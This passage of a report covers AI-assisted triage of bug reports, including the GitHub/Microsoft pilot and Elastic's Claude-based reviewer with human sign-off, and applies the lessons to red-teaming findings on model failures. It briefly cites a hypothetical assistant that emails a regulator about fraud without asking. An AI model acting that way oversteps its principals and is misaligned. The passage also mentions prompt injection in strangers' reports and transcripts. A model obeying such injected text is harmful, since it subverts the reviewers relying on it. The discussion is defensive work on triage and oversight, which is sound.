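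### Two pipelines that filter first

In November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft described a pilot that does most of the checking before maintainers see anything. The pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects, according to GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026).

The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes how Microsoft and GitHub processed the findings. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix for each. The scanning system also filters findings itself, using separate agents to debate, validate and try to exploit each one (InfoQ, 2026).

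The manual checks took about two days per project, which is roughly one person-hour per report if one person did them, or closer to seven if all seven people worked full-time. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. Glasswing had a lower fix rate, with 629 fixes for 5,087 reports, but the pilot's six projects belonged to a funding programme, while volunteers run many of the 680 projects that received Glasswing reports.

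The number of fixes also doesn't measure how many real flaws the filters discarded. In an earlier Microsoft test, the scanning system found 96% of the known flaws in one Windows component and all of those in another. But those were past flaws, and the test did not cover the hand-checking that produced the 99 reports.

Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, filters the bug bounty reports it receives. It received more than 1,390 in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) describes a triage system that costs about $2 per report.

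A Claude model first assesses each report in eight stages, which include checking whether it describes a real problem, who could realistically exploit that problem, and whether the attacker would gain anything new. A separate reviewer then scores the report before seeing the first analysis, and sends the case straight to a person if it disagrees with the conclusion. At this point, the system recommends rejecting about 70% of reports. It tries to reproduce some of the others on a temporary computer, and about half of those attempts confirm the finding. An engineer makes every final decision.

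Elastic's system agreed with engineers on 85% of 764 old reports. Engineers close most reports, so a program that rejected everything would also agree with them most of the time. In a sample of 300 reports, engineers had rejected about a third of those the system would have accepted. Elastic gives no matching figure for valid reports that the system rejected, which is the error that matters most when a machine filters first. Elastic says that performance on new reports is "the number that matters", but it tuned the system's rules on its whole history of 3,317 reports, so the 764 may not have been new to the system.

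Elastic's account of its mistakes may be more useful to a laboratory than the 85% figure. In over 30% of analyses, early versions adopted the report's own wording without checking it, so a report written up as critical tended to get a high rating. The biggest improvement came from giving the system base rates for how often engineers had accepted each type of report. Rules that worked on 300 reports failed on whole categories when Elastic tried them on all 3,317. A laboratory that tunes a judge on a few hundred transcripts should expect similar problems with its rarer failure types.

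Elastic's triage system is also exposed to prompt injection because it reads text written by strangers. Elastic therefore doesn't let the model take any external actions. A red-teaming judge faces a related risk when a transcript contains a prompt injection.

### Who should do the checking

The sender is in the best position to run basic tests. An investigator already has the scenario set up, so it can rerun a failure with the least effort, and a sender that must check its own findings has a reason to send fewer. But the sender often lacks local knowledge. Some Elastic features send requests to other servers by design, for instance, and a model without this information will report them as security holes. The sender also can't see whether someone else has already reported the same flaw.

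Those gaps are a reason to add a second filter at the receiving end, where a program can compare each finding with earlier ones and apply the organisation's own rules. This filter can discard real findings without anyone noticing, as the study of automatic dismissal found. Elastic limits that risk by having a person confirm every rejection, which uses up some of the time saved. If reading the system's summary takes ten minutes per report, 1,390 reports take about 230 hours, compared with about 1,040 hours without the system at 45 minutes each.

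Some maintainers want a proposed fix with each report. Bennée finds that a patch often explains a problem more clearly than the text around it. A patch that would restructure half the program is also a sign that the model has misunderstood how the program works.

How much time a patch saves depends on the project. A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects in GitHub's pilot, said that fixing flaws was now the hard part. At curl, understanding and confirming a problem usually takes longer than fixing it, so a patch saves less time. Requiring patches can also shift the excess from reports to code changes. curl has seen a steep rise in AI-assisted code changes, some from people who didn't seem to understand what their agent had written, and now limits each contributor to two open changes at a time.

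A laboratory could sensibly have the investigator do the reruns and tool checks on the assessment form, and have people who know the model's rules answer questions about what it is supposed to do.

### What carries over to model failures

A software bug report can include a test that crashes the program every time it runs, unless the bug depends on timing. But a model's behaviour varies between runs, and people may disagree about whether even a perfectly reproducible failure is wrong.

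| | Software bug | Model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A test that triggers the fault | A failure rate over many runs |
| Standard for "wrong" | Documentation and stated security limits | Behaviour guidelines, which may leave room for argument |
| Fix | Usually a change to specific code that people can read | Retraining or a safeguard, which may change other behaviour |
| Check on the fix | Run the same test again | Repeat the scenario many times and try others |

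The Glasswing rate of over 90% is probably too optimistic a forecast for red-teaming, because no simple test can determine whether a transcript shows deception or flattery.

People also dispute what counts as wrong in software, as curl's five findings show, and the documentation settled three of them. Laboratories could use their behaviour guidelines in the same way, but these won't settle every case. For example, an assistant might find evidence of fraud in a company's files and email a regulator without asking. Fifty reruns can show how often it does this, but reviewers may still disagree about whether it should. The laboratory needs someone with the authority to decide, and a record of the decision so that the next reviewer doesn't have to start again.

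The demand for a fix also has to change, because an investigator can't supply a short patch for a trained model. It can instead state precisely what should have happened, which is what makes a patch useful to a reviewer. A finding could include the shortest conversation that still produces the failure, the number of failures in 20 reruns, the rule the target broke and a reply that would have been acceptable. If the investigator can't name a rule or write a better reply, the finding may only describe something odd.

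Unlike curl and QEMU, a laboratory can also control how many findings it receives. If its reviewers can check 50 findings a week and its investigator produces 500 a week, it will build up a backlog the size of Glasswing's in just over a year. The laboratory could instead use some of the investigator's computing time to rerun existing findings, simplify their reproductions and search for duplicates among them.
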